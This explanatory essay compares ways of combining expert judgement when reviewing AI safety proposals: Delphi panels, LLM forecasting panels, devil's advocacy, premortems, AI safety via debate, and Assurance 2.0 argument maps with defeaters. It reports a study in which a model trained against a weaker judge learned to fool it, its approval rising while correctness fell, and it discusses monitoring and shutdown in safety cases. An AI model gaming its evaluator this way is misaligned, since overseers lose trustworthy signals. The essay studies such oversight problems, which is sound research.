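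The repliCATS project comes closer to reviewing research. Its groups use the IDEA protocol to predict whether published findings in the social and behavioural sciences will hold up when other researchers repeat the study. In a small validation study, the groups classified 84% of the findings correctly. For a random pair of findings, one that had replicated and one that had not, there was a 94% chance that the groups had scored the replicated one higher. These results are encouraging, but people who judge psychology experiments have many past replications to learn from, while reviewers of safety proposals have very few. The 84% figure also doesn't show how much the discussion helped, because good judges might have done nearly as well alone. *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds* (Schneider and Schramm, 2025) cites the project's work as evidence that discussion improves calibration, the match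 between stated probabilities and how often things happen, even when everyone has the same background material.

Revision helps only if the people who know most change their answers least. If Reviewer 2 stays at 50% because of good evidence, and the others move toward 50% because they find that evidence convincing, the median improves. If people move only because they dislike being in a minority, the median stays near the majority's original answer.

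In a 2005 experiment on probability forecasts, Rowe, Wright and McColl found that people whose first forecasts were better changed them less. Accuracy rose over the rounds when people saw either a statistical summary or written reasons from others, but not when they answered again without feedback. However, people in the minority also moved towards the majority when the majority was wrong, and seeing written reasons did not eliminate this. People's stated confidence did not predict how much they would change their forecasts.

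On the same panel, some experts may change their answers because an argument persuaded them, and others because they drifted toward the group. An editor can partly separate the two by keeping the first answers and asking everyone who changes an answer to name the argument that changed it. An explanation like "Models share mistakes more often than I had assumed" is a reason to take the new figure seriously, while "I seem to be an outlier" is a reason to go back to the old one.

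### A panel of 272 experts on AI risks

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk. They ran three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 people completed all three. For most questions, experts rated only the risks they said they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people rated each risk.

For each risk, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. They did this once assuming that current practices continue and once assuming that companies and governments take cost-effective precautions. They also rated how vulnerable various groups and industries were, and who was responsible for dealing with each risk. Between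 rounds they saw charts of everyone's ratings, unsigned comments, and summaries of those comments.

The average expert gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe if current practices continue. The figure for AI systems with dangerous capabilities, such as deception or weapons design, was 21.5%, and it fell to about 12% with precautions. These numbers may be too high. Saeri and colleagues point out that people who volunteer for such surveys may be unusually worried, and that specialists often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled general forecasters do.

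Saeri and colleagues report the final ratings but give no figures for how far views moved between rounds. The later questionnaires came with each expert's previous answers already filled in, which saved time but made it easy to leave them unchanged. The study is therefore good evidence of what these experts thought at the end of 2025, but it reveals little about what the Delphi rounds added. The data are public, so someone could calculate how far views moved.

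The remaining disagreement was mostly in the middle of the rating scales. For vulnerability and responsibility, consensus required at least 90% of answers to be within one point of the median and more than half to equal it. Groups of experts met this standard for 81% of the ratings with a median of "extremely vulnerable", but for only 14% of those with a median of "moderately vulnerable". Part of this difference is arithmetic, because a median of 5 out of 5 requires about half the group or more to choose 5, whereas a median of 3 can occur when hardly anyone chooses 3.

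Experts also disagreed sharply about how likely catastrophe is, especially for risks with no historical record, such as AI systems pursuing goals that conflict with human ones. One expert doubted that current systems could form their own goals, while others expected substantial or severe harm. Saeri and colleagues think better evidence could settle much of the disagreement about who is vulnerable, but that the disagreement about who is responsible is largely about values.

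Some of the experts may have been judging different policies. The survey described the precautions in a single sentence to avoid steering the experts, so one person might have imagined strict laws and another a few voluntary tests. If so, both could be right about the policies they had in mind, as the different-conditions reading suggests.

The study ranked risks but did not ask the experts which precautions would reduce them. A panel could agree that undetected faults in AI research are dangerous and still not know whether the checker would catch them. Saeri and colleagues suggest a separate Delphi study of how effective and practical different precautions are.

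### Panels made of language models

A three-round human panel typically takes three or four months, according to *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026), and experts can be expensive. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) tried using language models instead to estimate probabilities for individual claims and doubts. They could then combine these probabilities into an overall level of confidence in a *safety case*, a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

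The panel had 50 simulated experts in 40 roles, such as technology futurist and macroeconomist. All 50 were copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, set to give more varied answers. After each round, the copies received the group's statistics and one another's answers. The process stopped when the spread of answers (standard deviation) fell below 10 percentage points, or after five rounds.

Barrett and colleagues tested the panel on 100 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting website Metaculus. The questions had appeared after the model's training data ended, and their answers were known by the time of the test. On these questions the panel was better calibrated than the website's human forecasters, even though the humans could use more recent news. But good calibration alone doesn't make a forecast useful. If 40% of the events happen, someone who answers "40%" to every question is perfectly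 calibrated but gives no information about which events are more likely.

The formula for the final answer weighted each simulated expert by 1 divided by the standard deviation of its answers across rounds, so experts whose answers changed little got more weight. Suppose one expert answers 80%, 82% and 81%, while another starts at 80%, reads a strong objection, and then answers 50% twice. The first expert gets about 17 times as much weight as the second. Applied to their last answers, the formula gives 79%, while a plain average gives 65.5%.

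Giving more weight to members who change their answers less seems a strange way to finish a procedure meant to let people revise. Members may hold steady because of what they know, as in the 2005 experiment, or because they ignore the feedback. On a human panel, this formula would reward members for refusing to learn, and anyone who never changed an answer would get infinite weight unless the organiser set a limit.

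Using a single model for the whole panel is probably a bigger problem. Even different language models share many mistakes, and copies of one model are likely to share more, even when their prompts assign them different roles. The spread of their answers may also partly reflect the model's randomness setting.

Still, Barrett and colleagues found that the panel tended to disagree more on questions it got wrong (p = 0.053). If disagreement and error were unrelated, a difference at least this large would appear by chance about 5% of the time. The result is suggestive but just misses the usual threshold of 0.05. It may also arise simply because a panel that averages 50% has more room to disagree than one that averages 95%, and predictions near 50% are often wrong. An editor could reasonably treat a wide spread of predictions as a reason to investigate, but should be much less reassured by a narrow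 one from copies of the same model.

Schneider and Schramm tested mixed panels with stronger models. They gave 202 forecasting questions to groups of three models. The mixed groups contained GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the other groups contained three copies of one of these. Each member made a forecast, read the others' forecasts and reasons, and revised its own forecast once. The table gives the groups' log loss, a score that penalises confident mistakes heavily. Lower scores are better.

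| Group | Before the exchange | After the exchange |
|---|---|---|
| Different models, same information | 0.501 | 0.481 |
| Different models, different information | 0.475 | 0.453 |
| Copies of one model, same information | 0.525 | 0.545 |
| Copies of one model, different information | 0.517 | 0.525 |

The mixed groups improved by about 4%, and the copies got slightly worse. Only the change in the first row was statistically significant (p = 0.017), and it would miss the 0.0125 threshold of a strict correction for four comparisons, so the evidence that exchanging views helps is modest. The mixed groups also started ahead of the copies, by 0.024 with the same information and 0.042 with different information. Both leads are larger than the mixed groups' later gains from the exchange, so an editor with limited time should probably look for different models before adding more rounds.

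Lorenz and Fritz had panels of five simulated experts predict how often AI agents would succeed at cybersecurity tasks, given the success rates of other agents. With GPT-5.1 or Claude Opus 4.1 playing the experts, the correlation between predictions and real results was between 0.91 and 0.98, where 1 is perfect. The average error was about 5 or 6 percentage points, compared with 12 to 20 for guessing the average of the other agents. The experts answered only once in this test, so it doesn't show whether Delphi rounds improve the estimates. The ranges they gave were also too narrow, and contained the true value in only 39% to 80% of cases.

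When Lorenz and Fritz hid the names of the agents and the tests, most of this accuracy disappeared, and on two of the three sets of tasks the correlation became negative. The panels had apparently relied on what they knew about particular models. A new safety proposal has no reputation for them to draw on, so they may judge it considerably less accurately.

Lorenz and Fritz also repeated three human expert studies, this time with two rounds, and the simulated panels agreed with the human ones on most quantities. In a study of ransomware, software that locks up a victim's files for payment, they traced one persistent gap to an ambiguous question that had led to different assumptions. After they clarified the question and asked it again, the estimates became consistent.

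The best reason to use such a panel may be that the editor can easily rerun it. The editor could run it once with the checker's trial result and once without, to see how much the estimate depends on that figure. The five human reviewers can't do this because they have already read the trial.

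## Red-team debates and appointed critics

On a Delphi panel, Reviewer 2 may drop an objection simply because nobody else shares it. An organiser can guard against this by assigning someone to disagree. A *red team* is a group assigned to find faults in a plan or system. Organised critics can work in several ways, each giving an editor something different.

In *devil's advocacy*, one person or group attacks the plan, and the planners answer or revise it. In *dialectical inquiry*, the critics identify the plan's assumptions and build a rival plan on the opposite assumptions. Both sides then argue about which assumptions are more believable. In a *premortem*, everyone supposes that the plan has already failed and explains why. In a *debate*, two sides argue in front of a judge, who decides which is right.

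| Method | Instruction to the critics of the checker | What the editor gets |
|---|---|---|
| Devil's advocacy | "Attack the proposal." | Objections and the proposer's answers |
| Dialectical inquiry | "Assume the two models share blind spots, and design a safeguard that works anyway." | A rival proposal, perhaps one in which people check a random sample of reports |
| Premortem | "Two years from now, a serious fault has got past the checker. Explain how." | A list of possible causes |
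| Debate | "Persuade the editor that claim B is false, while a colleague defends it." | A judgement on one claim |

Dialectical inquiry is the most demanding of these methods because someone has to design a rival plan. Cosier, a management researcher, suggested that groups might get the same benefit from a devil's advocate, who makes people re-examine their assumptions but doesn't have to design an alternative.

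### Groups with and without a critic

In 1986, Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan compared groups of students who worked on a strategic business decision using devil's advocacy, dialectical inquiry or discussion until they reached a consensus. Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry both led to better recommendations and assumptions than consensus did, and dialectical inquiry led to the best assumptions. But members of the consensus groups were happier, accepted the decision more readily and were keener to keep working together.

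*The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision‐making* (Schweiger and Sandberg, 1989) compared the groups' work with that of their individual members. Groups with organised conflict did better than their average member, while consensus groups showed no clear improvement. Beating the average member is a fairly weak test, since a group can do that and still do worse than its best member.

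Charles Schwenk combined many such experiments in a 1990 meta-analysis. De Dreu and Weingart (2003) summarise it as showing that people who heard from a devil's advocate made better judgements than people who didn't, but they warn that the benefit of disagreement disappears quickly as conflict becomes more intense. *Uncovering hidden profiles* reports an experiment on groups whose members held different facts. Devil's advocacy led to better decisions than free discussion, but also to more personal friction, which could make a decision harder to carry out.

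It is less clear whether devil's advocacy or dialectical inquiry works better. Stone, Sivitanides and Magro gave 25 groups a complicated planning task (*Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*). The devil's advocacy groups produced better assumptions but took longer. In *The Boundaries Extended* (1991), students and experienced managers ran companies in a business game, and dialectical inquiry left the companies in the best long-term position. Fjermestad reviewed 52 studies (*Structured Conflict Approaches used in Strategic Decision Making*, 2019) and found that experiments, mostly with students, favour devil's advocacy, while case and field studies, mostly with working managers, support dialectical inquiry. Managers may get more out of a rival plan because they know enough to design a good one. Dialectical inquiry may also look better in field studies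 because it is harder to tell what would have happened without it.

Many of these experiments are small and decades old, and such results don't always hold up. *The replication crisis has led to positive structural, procedural, and community changes* (Korbmacher, Azevedo and colleagues, 2023) describes a project that repeated 100 psychology studies and judged only 39% of the replications successful. In a larger pool of replications, the figure was 64%. Still, the advantage of having a critic has appeared often enough that it is probably real. The choice between the two methods can depend on whether the editor needs an alternative to the checker or only wants to know what is wrong with it.

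### Critics who mean it

An appointed critic may not believe the criticism. Social psychologist Charlan Nemeth doubted that role-played dissent works as well as sincere dissent, and describes two tests of this in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018).

In the first experiment, participants used computers to discuss how much compensation an injured person should receive, but the messages they saw from the others were scripted. Participants favoured a low sum, under $150,000, and two of their supposed colleagues agreed. In some groups, a third colleague argued for a high sum, either as a sincere opinion or because the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate. The arguments were identical. When participants wrote down their thoughts about the case afterwards, those who had faced sincere dissent considered both sides, while those who had faced a devil's advocate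 came up with more reasons for their original view.

For the second test, Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, had groups discuss a management problem and then asked each participant for solutions. Sincere dissent led to more and better solutions than any of three versions of devil's advocacy. The assignment seemed to remove the benefit even in the version where everyone knew the devil's advocate believed the assigned position. Nemeth attributes this to people responding differently to someone playing a part, partly because they cannot persuade that person to change sides.

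This is consistent with Schwenk's meta-analysis, since a devil's advocate may be better than no critic but worse than a sincere one. Nemeth also measured how other people thought, whereas an editor may care more about the objection itself. A flaw in a proof is real even if the person who found it was playing a role. Sincerity probably matters more when an objection depends on judgement and the proposer can easily dismiss it. The editor of the checker proposal already has three sincere critics and would do better to give them time to speak than to ask Reviewer 4 to play devil's advocate.

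Something similar may be true of language models. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) reports that models persuade a judge more effectively when they argue for what they already believe.

### Assuming that the plan has failed

A premortem lets people criticise a plan without having to oppose it. The psychologist Gary Klein describes the procedure in *Performing a Project Premortem* (2007). The leader tells the team that the project has failed spectacularly, and everyone privately writes down every reason they can think of for the failure. Each person then reads out one reason at a time until the leader has recorded them all. In one session, a team member who had said nothing during a long kickoff meeting pointed out that an algorithm would take hours to run on laptops in the field. The developers turned out to have a shortcut they had been reluctant to mention.

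Klein's article says that imagining an event has already happened improves people's ability to identify reasons for it correctly by 30%. Collins, in *The premortem*, checked the 1989 experiment behind this claim and found that people had listed about 30% more reasons, but that nobody had assessed whether the reasons were any good.

Better evidence comes from a 2016 experiment that Collins describes, in which 101 programme managers and engineers worked in teams of four to six. Each team had 45 minutes to find risks in a plan to fit a torpedo with a new kind of fuse. Senior academics scored the results without knowing which method a team had used. Premortem teams found more risks that were both creative and plausible than brainstorming teams did, and more of the unexpected problems that had occurred in the real project behind the exercise. Safety reviewers need to find such unexpected problems,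 but the experiment tested only one scenario and is only one study.

Other studies mostly measure confidence. In a 2010 experiment with 178 students, a premortem reduced confidence in an epidemic lockdown plan about twice as much as listing pros and cons did. Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott's *Premortem* (2020) found a similar drop among students evaluating a cybersecurity plan, and no clear difference between those who worked alone and those who worked in groups. Lower confidence is an improvement only if people were too confident. A premortem would probably also make them less sure of a good plan, so the editor should use it to collect objections and ask for verdicts separately.

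The objections raised in a premortem may also tend to blame causes that nobody involved could control. In *Problems with Premortems* (2021), Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer ran four studies with 2,345 people, who made sports predictions, set health goals or solved anagrams. The premortem made them less confident, but also more likely to blame an imagined failure on things like bad luck or the weather. They were no more likely to do anything to improve their results. If the proposer of the checker took part in a premortem, they might say "a new model behaved in ways nobody could have predicted" sooner than "I tested it on easy faults".

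### Debate before a judge who knows less

With all these methods, someone still has to decide which criticisms are right. This is hard when the critics know much more than that person, and it will get harder as AI models produce research that people can't check. In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed that two equally capable AI systems argue about the answer to a question while a person judges. They hoped it would be harder to lie convincingly than to refute a lie.

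Suppose the editor wants to know whether the checker's trial was sound but has no time to read 400 pages of records. One side says that the planted faults resembled real ones. The other says they didn't, because most were simple arithmetic slips. The first replies that only a fifth were. The debaters have now narrowed a question about the whole trial to one the editor can answer in ten minutes, by looking at 20 of the faults and counting the arithmetic slips.

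Irving and colleagues supported the idea with an analogy from the theory of computation. A judge with limited time who hears only one side can settle questions in a class called NP, where a correct "yes" has a proof short enough to check. If two sides debate perfectly, the same judge can settle questions in PSPACE, a class that most computer scientists believe is much larger. It includes questions about whether a player of certain games can win no matter how the opponent moves. The result also assumes that the judge makes no mistake about the final point, so researchers still had to find out how real debates turn out.

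*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) summarises early debate experiments, whose results depended heavily on what the debaters and the judge could each see. In 2022, short debates failed to help people answer questions about a text. In 2023 and 2024, debates helped when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't see, but results were mixed when there was no hidden text. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes a more worrying finding from 2024 about the alternative to debate, in which the judge hears from a single adviser. Judges became less accurate as the adviser became more capable, because they agreed with it more often.

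Researchers usually compare debate with a single AI adviser that argues for an answer they assign, which is right half the time. The judge can ask the adviser questions. Two recent studies made this comparison with human judges.

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) asked 68 people with either mainstream or sceptical views about COVID-19 to judge whether claims about the disease were true. The debaters and advisers were copies of GPT-4o with access to relevant sources. Carro and colleagues asked 507 people, across several experiments, about ten scientific and technological developments, such as supersonic aircraft. Claude Opus 4.5 played the debaters, who each had three turns of up to 100 words.

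| Study | Method | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | Debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| Rahman and colleagues | One adviser | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Carro and colleagues | One adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |

Both studies favour debate, and Rahman and colleagues' is the more convincing, with 448 sessions of each kind. In that study, debate also gave people a better sense of how sure to be. The Brier score, which measures errors in stated probabilities (lower is better), was 0.231 for debate and 0.335 for the single adviser, while always answering "50%" would score 0.25. Most of the accuracy advantage came from people with mainstream views. For sceptics, the difference between the two methods could have been chance.

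In Carro and colleagues' study, the debate group's first answers were worse than guessing, so some of its improvement may be due to an unlucky start. The final scores differ by nine percentage points, which could easily be chance with only 80 or 90 people in each group.

The comparison also puts the adviser at somewhat of a disadvantage. Rahman and colleagues' figures imply that people ended up correct about 84% of the time when the adviser was right and 37% when it was wrong. If those rates stayed the same, an adviser who was right 70% of the time would do about as well as a debate. An editor with a very reliable adviser may therefore not need a debate, but it's hard to know who is reliable on a new safety proposal.

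Carro and colleagues also tested groups of human judges. When the judges voted separately after a debate and the researchers gave more weight to confident votes, the groups were right 65.3% of the time. Discussion didn't improve accuracy, which was 63.0% before the judges discussed the debate and 62.2% afterwards.

AI judges gave less consistent results. Rahman and colleagues told AI judges to imitate people with particular backgrounds and beliefs, and these judges were right 78.5% of the time after a debate. In Carro and colleagues' tests, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%, but lowered the accuracy of Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, from 72% to 48%. Three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 were less accurate when they had to agree on an answer than when a majority vote decided it.

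Debate may be more useful for training models than for questioning them. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Gemini model to solve maths problems, with a weaker model as the judge. When the judge saw only the solutions, the model learned to fool it, and the judge's approval kept rising while the share of correct answers fell. In the debate version, the same model also learned to criticise solutions, earning a reward when the judge rejected them. The judge then stayed accurate for much longer. At its best, the debate-trained model solved 74.7% of new problems, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when trained on the true answers. The two-point gain is small, but the stability matters more because, outside mathematics, it would be hard to tell when the model had started to get worse.

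### What a debate does to the reviewers' objections

A debate can get rid of a bad objection quickly. If Reviewer 1 claims that the checker misses most faults in proofs, someone who knows the trial can point to records that contradict this. The same objection might stay on a merged list because nobody had a reason to check it.

One objection to debate is that it rewards persuasion, and Kenton and colleagues saw this happen. In early runs, the AI critic wrote longer and longer criticisms and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. Limiting criticisms to 150 words fixed the problem, but it also kept the critic from making subtler points. Kenton and colleagues think that training with debate will probably produce critics that fool the judge unless designers restrict them.

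Defenders of debate can reply that a single adviser has just as much reason to mislead, with nobody there to object. They can also point to a 2024 experiment in which judges became more accurate as the debaters became more persuasive, which could happen if skill helps the correct side more. This defense is fairly convincing for questions with checkable evidence, but weaker for disputes about how future models will behave, where the judge may have little to judge by except how well each side argues.

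Debate also narrows attention to a few points. Its defenders consider this an advantage because a judge who can't check everything should check the most doubtful step. If the critic's chosen objection fails, the others should fail too, but only if the critic knew which objection was best. A debater can also make a long argument containing an error that neither side can locate. Researchers call this an *obfuscated argument*, and a debate design from 2025 tries to deal with it, so far mainly in theory. The editor learns what matters when a critic wins with a fatal objection, but learns much less when the critic loses, because the fatal objection may be one that nobody raised.

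The five reviewers don't divide neatly into two sides, either. Reviewer 3 agrees with the proposer about everything except cost, and would make an odd partner for Reviewer 2. Defenders of debate would hold separate debates about claims A, B and C. That is sensible, and it lets people argue for what they believe, with Reviewer 2 attacking claim B and Reviewer 4 defending it. But it takes three times as long, and someone still has to combine the results.

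Splitting the dispute doesn't help when both sides of one debate are partly right. Reviewer 1 may be right about models two years from now and Reviewer 4 about today's models, but a judge who has to pick a winner can't record that. In both studies with human judges, every question had one right answer and one wrong one, so neither study shows how debate would handle such a case. The editor could let the judge answer "it depends" and explain what it depends on, though debaters trying to win have little reason to suggest that answer.

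## Attaching each objection to the claim it attacks

A debate settles the point the two sides argued about, but the editor still has to work out how the result affects the rest of the proposal. If Reviewer 2 wins on claim B, the checker might be useless, or there might just be one less reason to trust it. An *argument map* makes it easier to see which. It is a diagram with the proposal's main claim at the top, the claims it depends on below that, the evidence at the bottom, and each objection attached to the part it attacks.

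Safety engineers draw similar maps when they write safety cases for aircraft or nuclear plants. The computer scientists Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby set out a strict version of the practice in *Assurance 2.0* (2020). Their method includes searching systematically for doubts and recording how the safety case addresses them.

### The checker proposal as a map

Suppose the proposer's top claim is that a laboratory should rely on reports the checker has passed. This claim depends on A, B and C, and on the unwritten assumption that the three together are enough. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, call such a statement a *side-claim*. They want it written out so that gaps in the reasoning are easier to notice and challenge.

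| Part of the map | Support offered | Objection attached |
|---|---|---|
| A: the checker catches serious faults | The trial | It misses the faults that people also miss (Reviewer 1) |
| The trial itself | Its records | The planted faults were easier than real ones |
| B: the two models' mistakes are independent | Different companies trained them | Models from different companies often make the same mistakes (Reviewer 2) |
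| C: the cost is bearable | An estimate of computing costs | A skilled person has to resolve every alarm (Reviewer 3) |
| Side-claim: A, B and C are enough | None | Sound reports can all rest on one unproven assumption |

Drawing the map solves several problems that a plain list of objections does not. The nearly redundant objections about shared training data and shared false proofs both go under claim B, so the editor is less likely to count them twice. The complaint about easy planted faults goes under the trial, separate from Reviewer 1's objection to claim A itself. The last objection in the table doesn't contradict A, B or C, so it would have been hard to place without the side-claim.

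Reviewers 4 and 5 raised no objections, and their approval doesn't cancel anyone else's. The editor can still ask them why they accept claim B, and add a good answer to the map as a reply to Reviewer 2. If they say they hadn't thought about it, their acceptance is very little evidence for the claim.

### How one doubt affects the claims above it

In a safety case, a *defeater* is a recorded doubt about a particular claim, inference or piece of evidence. *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby, 2024) lets critics attach a defeater to any part of the argument, even one as vague as "I think there's something missing here". Someone then has to investigate it. The defeater is *sustained* if the investigation confirms the doubt and *refuted* if it shows that the doubt was wrong.

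Every claim on the map is true, false or *unsupported*. A claim that rests on other claims counts as true only when all of them, including any side-claim, are true. An ordinary defeater, whether sustained or not yet examined, makes its target unsupported unless someone refutes it. The proposer needs to change the proposal or its argument if the defeater is sustained, and to investigate the defeater if nobody has examined it yet.

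Some defeaters directly negate a claim, such as "the two models' mistakes are not independent". If such a defeater is sustained, the claim becomes false, but the claims above it still become only unsupported. Calling them false would be a logical error, because a conclusion can be true even when one argument for it fails. For example, the checker might be worth having even if its mistakes overlap somewhat with the first model's.

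So if Reviewer 2 attaches an ordinary doubt to claim B, that claim becomes unsupported, and so does the top claim, even though the other four reviewers approve. The rule is severe because a careless doubt blocks the proposal as much as a careful one until someone deals with it. It suits a team that is still building its safety case better than an editor with a deadline.

The proposer can answer with a second defeater aimed at the first, for example by showing that this pair of models rarely makes the same mistakes in research reports. If that holds up, Reviewer 2's objection no longer counts against claim B, but it stays on the map as a note for anyone who later has the same worry. *Defeater Cards* (2026) recommends recording the reasons for each doubt, the assumptions behind it and its severity, especially when someone dismisses the doubt. If the proposer later replaced the checker with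 a different model, a reader could see from the note that the old reply might no longer work.

Assurance 2.0 aims for a case that is *indefeasible*, meaning that its assessors have identified the credible doubts and are confident that none of those remaining would change the decision. Assessors can accept a small doubt as a *residual risk* if they explain why its likelihood and possible harm are tolerable. They also have to watch how many such doubts there are. A later report, *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025), gives the example of automated software analysis that leaves some questions for people to settle by hand, where ten such questions might be acceptable but a hundred might not.

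New kinds of AI system make residual risks harder to assess. Barrett and colleagues studied a safety case that relies on monitoring to catch new types of cyberattack. Some doubt will always remain about whether the monitoring would catch an attack nobody has imagined. To decide whether that doubt is small enough to accept, we would need to estimate the harm such an attack could do, which is hard. They suggest putting more weight on resilience, so that society could cope with an attack that got through.

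Counting doubts is a poor substitute for examining them. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (Diemert, Shortt and Weber, 2024) describes a measure based on how many defeaters, or doubts about the case, its author has resolved out of the total, such as nine out of ten. The measure doesn't define how much confidence should rise with each resolved defeater, and the tenth could be the fatal objection.

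### When a reply restores a claim

In 1995 the computer scientist Phan Minh Dung described objections and replies in a much more general form. His *argumentation framework* records which arguments attack which others and leaves out their content. The most cautious way to use it starts by accepting every argument that nothing attacks and rejecting every argument that those attack. It then accepts any argument whose attackers have all been rejected, and repeats these steps until nothing changes.

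Take three arguments about the trial:

- *a*: The checker catches serious faults, because it missed only 5% of them in the trial.
- *b*: The planted faults were easier than real ones, so the trial doesn't show this. (This attacks *a*.)
- *c*: The researchers copied the planted faults from real reports, so they were not easier. (This attacks *b*.)

The editor can work out the result in three steps:

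1. Nothing attacks *c*, so the editor accepts it.
2. *c* attacks *b*, so the editor rejects *b*.
3. *b* was the only argument against *a*, so the editor accepts *a* again.

Without *c*, the editor would have accepted *b* and rejected *a*. Even if five reviewers had all made objection *b*, the outcome would have been the same, because one good reply answers all five. If it turned out that the researchers had copied only the simplest faults from real reports, *c* would fail, *b* would stand again, and the editor would reject *a*.

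Sometimes two arguments attack each other. For example, one reviewer thinks the planted faults were easy, another thinks they were as hard as real ones, and neither has further evidence. The cautious procedure accepts neither argument. Dung also defined bolder procedures, which look for the largest sets of arguments that don't attack each other and that contain a reply to every outside attack. This case has two such sets, one for each reviewer. They show the editor the two positions clearly but give no reason to choose between them.

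Bloomfield and Rushby's method is more modest. It identifies which parts of a safety case are still open to question, and doesn't try to work out what to believe when arguments conflict. In both approaches, though, an attack either defeats its target completely or has no effect. Even if the editor is only 60% sure that the researchers copied the faults from real reports, *c* still restores *a* completely. The editor needs probabilities to account for that uncertainty.

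### Two ways of adding up doubt

Suppose the proposer has replaced claim B with the weaker claim that the models' mistakes overlap little enough for the checker to be useful. The editor puts the probability of A at 80%, of the new B at 60% and of C at 90%, and is certain that the three together are enough. The argument then holds if all three claims are true. By the ordinary rules of probability, the chance of that is

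P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B if A is true) × P(C if A and B are true).

If the claims are independent, learning that A is true doesn't change the probability of B or C. The formula becomes a simple *product* of the three probabilities:

0.8 × 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.432.

The other method, the *sum of doubts*, starts from the ways the argument could fail. The doubt about a claim is 1 minus its probability, so the doubts here are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.1. The argument fails if at least one claim is false, and the chance of that can't be greater than the three doubts added together. It is usually smaller, because adding them counts any case where two claims are false twice. Therefore

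P(A and B and C) ≥ 1 − (0.2 + 0.4 + 0.1) = 0.3.

Multiplying the three probabilities gives a 43% chance that all three claims are true, but this assumes the claims are independent. Summing the doubts doesn't require that assumption, which is its main advantage, although Barrett and colleagues describe it as if it did. It gives a lower bound of 30%, however the claims are related. The upper bound is 60%, the probability of the least likely claim, because the three claims can't all be true more often than that one is.

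That is still only the chance that this argument succeeds. The laboratory might be right to use the checker for a reason the proposer never mentioned.

### Seven components in a cyber-misuse case

Barrett and colleagues applied both methods to part of a safety case about cyberattacks. The claim was that the developer would detect a new type of AI-enabled attack and take the model offline within seven days. It rested on three smaller claims, each with its own evidence and a side-claim about whether that evidence was good enough. The probabilities are made up for illustration.

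| Claim | Probability given the evidence | Probability of the side-claim | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring detects the attack within one day | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.48 |
| The developer updates the safety case within five days | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| The developer takes the model offline within one day | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.56 |

A seventh component, with a probability of 0.8, is the side-claim that the three steps follow one another without delay. The product of all seven is

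0.48 × 0.81 × 0.56 × 0.8 ≈ 0.17.

The seven doubts add up to 1.5, and 1 minus 1.5 is −0.5. A probability can't be negative, so the lower bound is 0. Each of the seven figures is at least 60%, but the argument as a whole has about a one in six chance of holding.

Barrett and colleagues then asked how sure a developer would have to be of each component to reach 95% overall. If all seven have the same probability *p*, the product method requires *p*⁷ = 0.95, so *p* is about 0.9927. The sum of doubts requires the seven doubts to add up to 0.05, so each can be about 0.0071 and *p* is about 0.9929. Both methods therefore require about 99.3% confidence in every component. One component involves predicting whether executives would switch off a profitable model, and it is hard to see how anyone could be 99.3% sure of that. A full safety case is much larger, and with 50 components the developer would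 need about 99.9% confidence in each.

The doubts here are small, so two claims are rarely both false and the two methods give nearly the same result. The results differ much more when the doubts are large, as in the original example.

The calculation can help a developer decide what to work on, even if nobody trusts the final 17%. The two defeaters on this part of the map were evidence that new kinds of attack have sometimes gone unnoticed for weeks and evidence that managers under pressure don't follow shutdown plans. Barrett and colleagues supposed that refuting the first would raise the 0.6 for detection to 0.85 and the total to 25%. Refuting the second would raise the 0.8 for shutdown to 0.9 and the total to only 20%. The worry about detection matters more, at least with these numbers.

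They also propose a priority score that adds this improvement to the probability that the defeater is right, then divides the sum by the effort needed to investigate it. The doubt about detection scores 1.38 and the one about shutdown 0.85. But the improvements are only 0.08 and 0.03, while the probabilities are 0.75 and 0.65, so the improvements barely affect the scores. A team using this formula would need to weight its parts, and Barrett and colleagues recommend testing how much the weights change the ranking.

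### Why averaging hides separate objections

The same arithmetic applies when the doubts come from different people. Suppose each of five reviewers finds a different objection to a proposal, and each objection has a 30% chance of being both true and fatal. A reviewer who considers only their own objection will give the proposal a 70% chance of working, so the average of the five estimates is also 70%.

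But the proposal survives only if all five objections turn out to be wrong or harmless. If they are independent, the chance of that is

0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.17.

The average is far too high because it treats the five figures as estimates of the same thing, when they describe five separate risks. Every expert said 70%, but the correct answer is lower than that. Objections like these point to separate faults, so assuming that the truth lies somewhere between the experts' verdicts gives a badly wrong answer.

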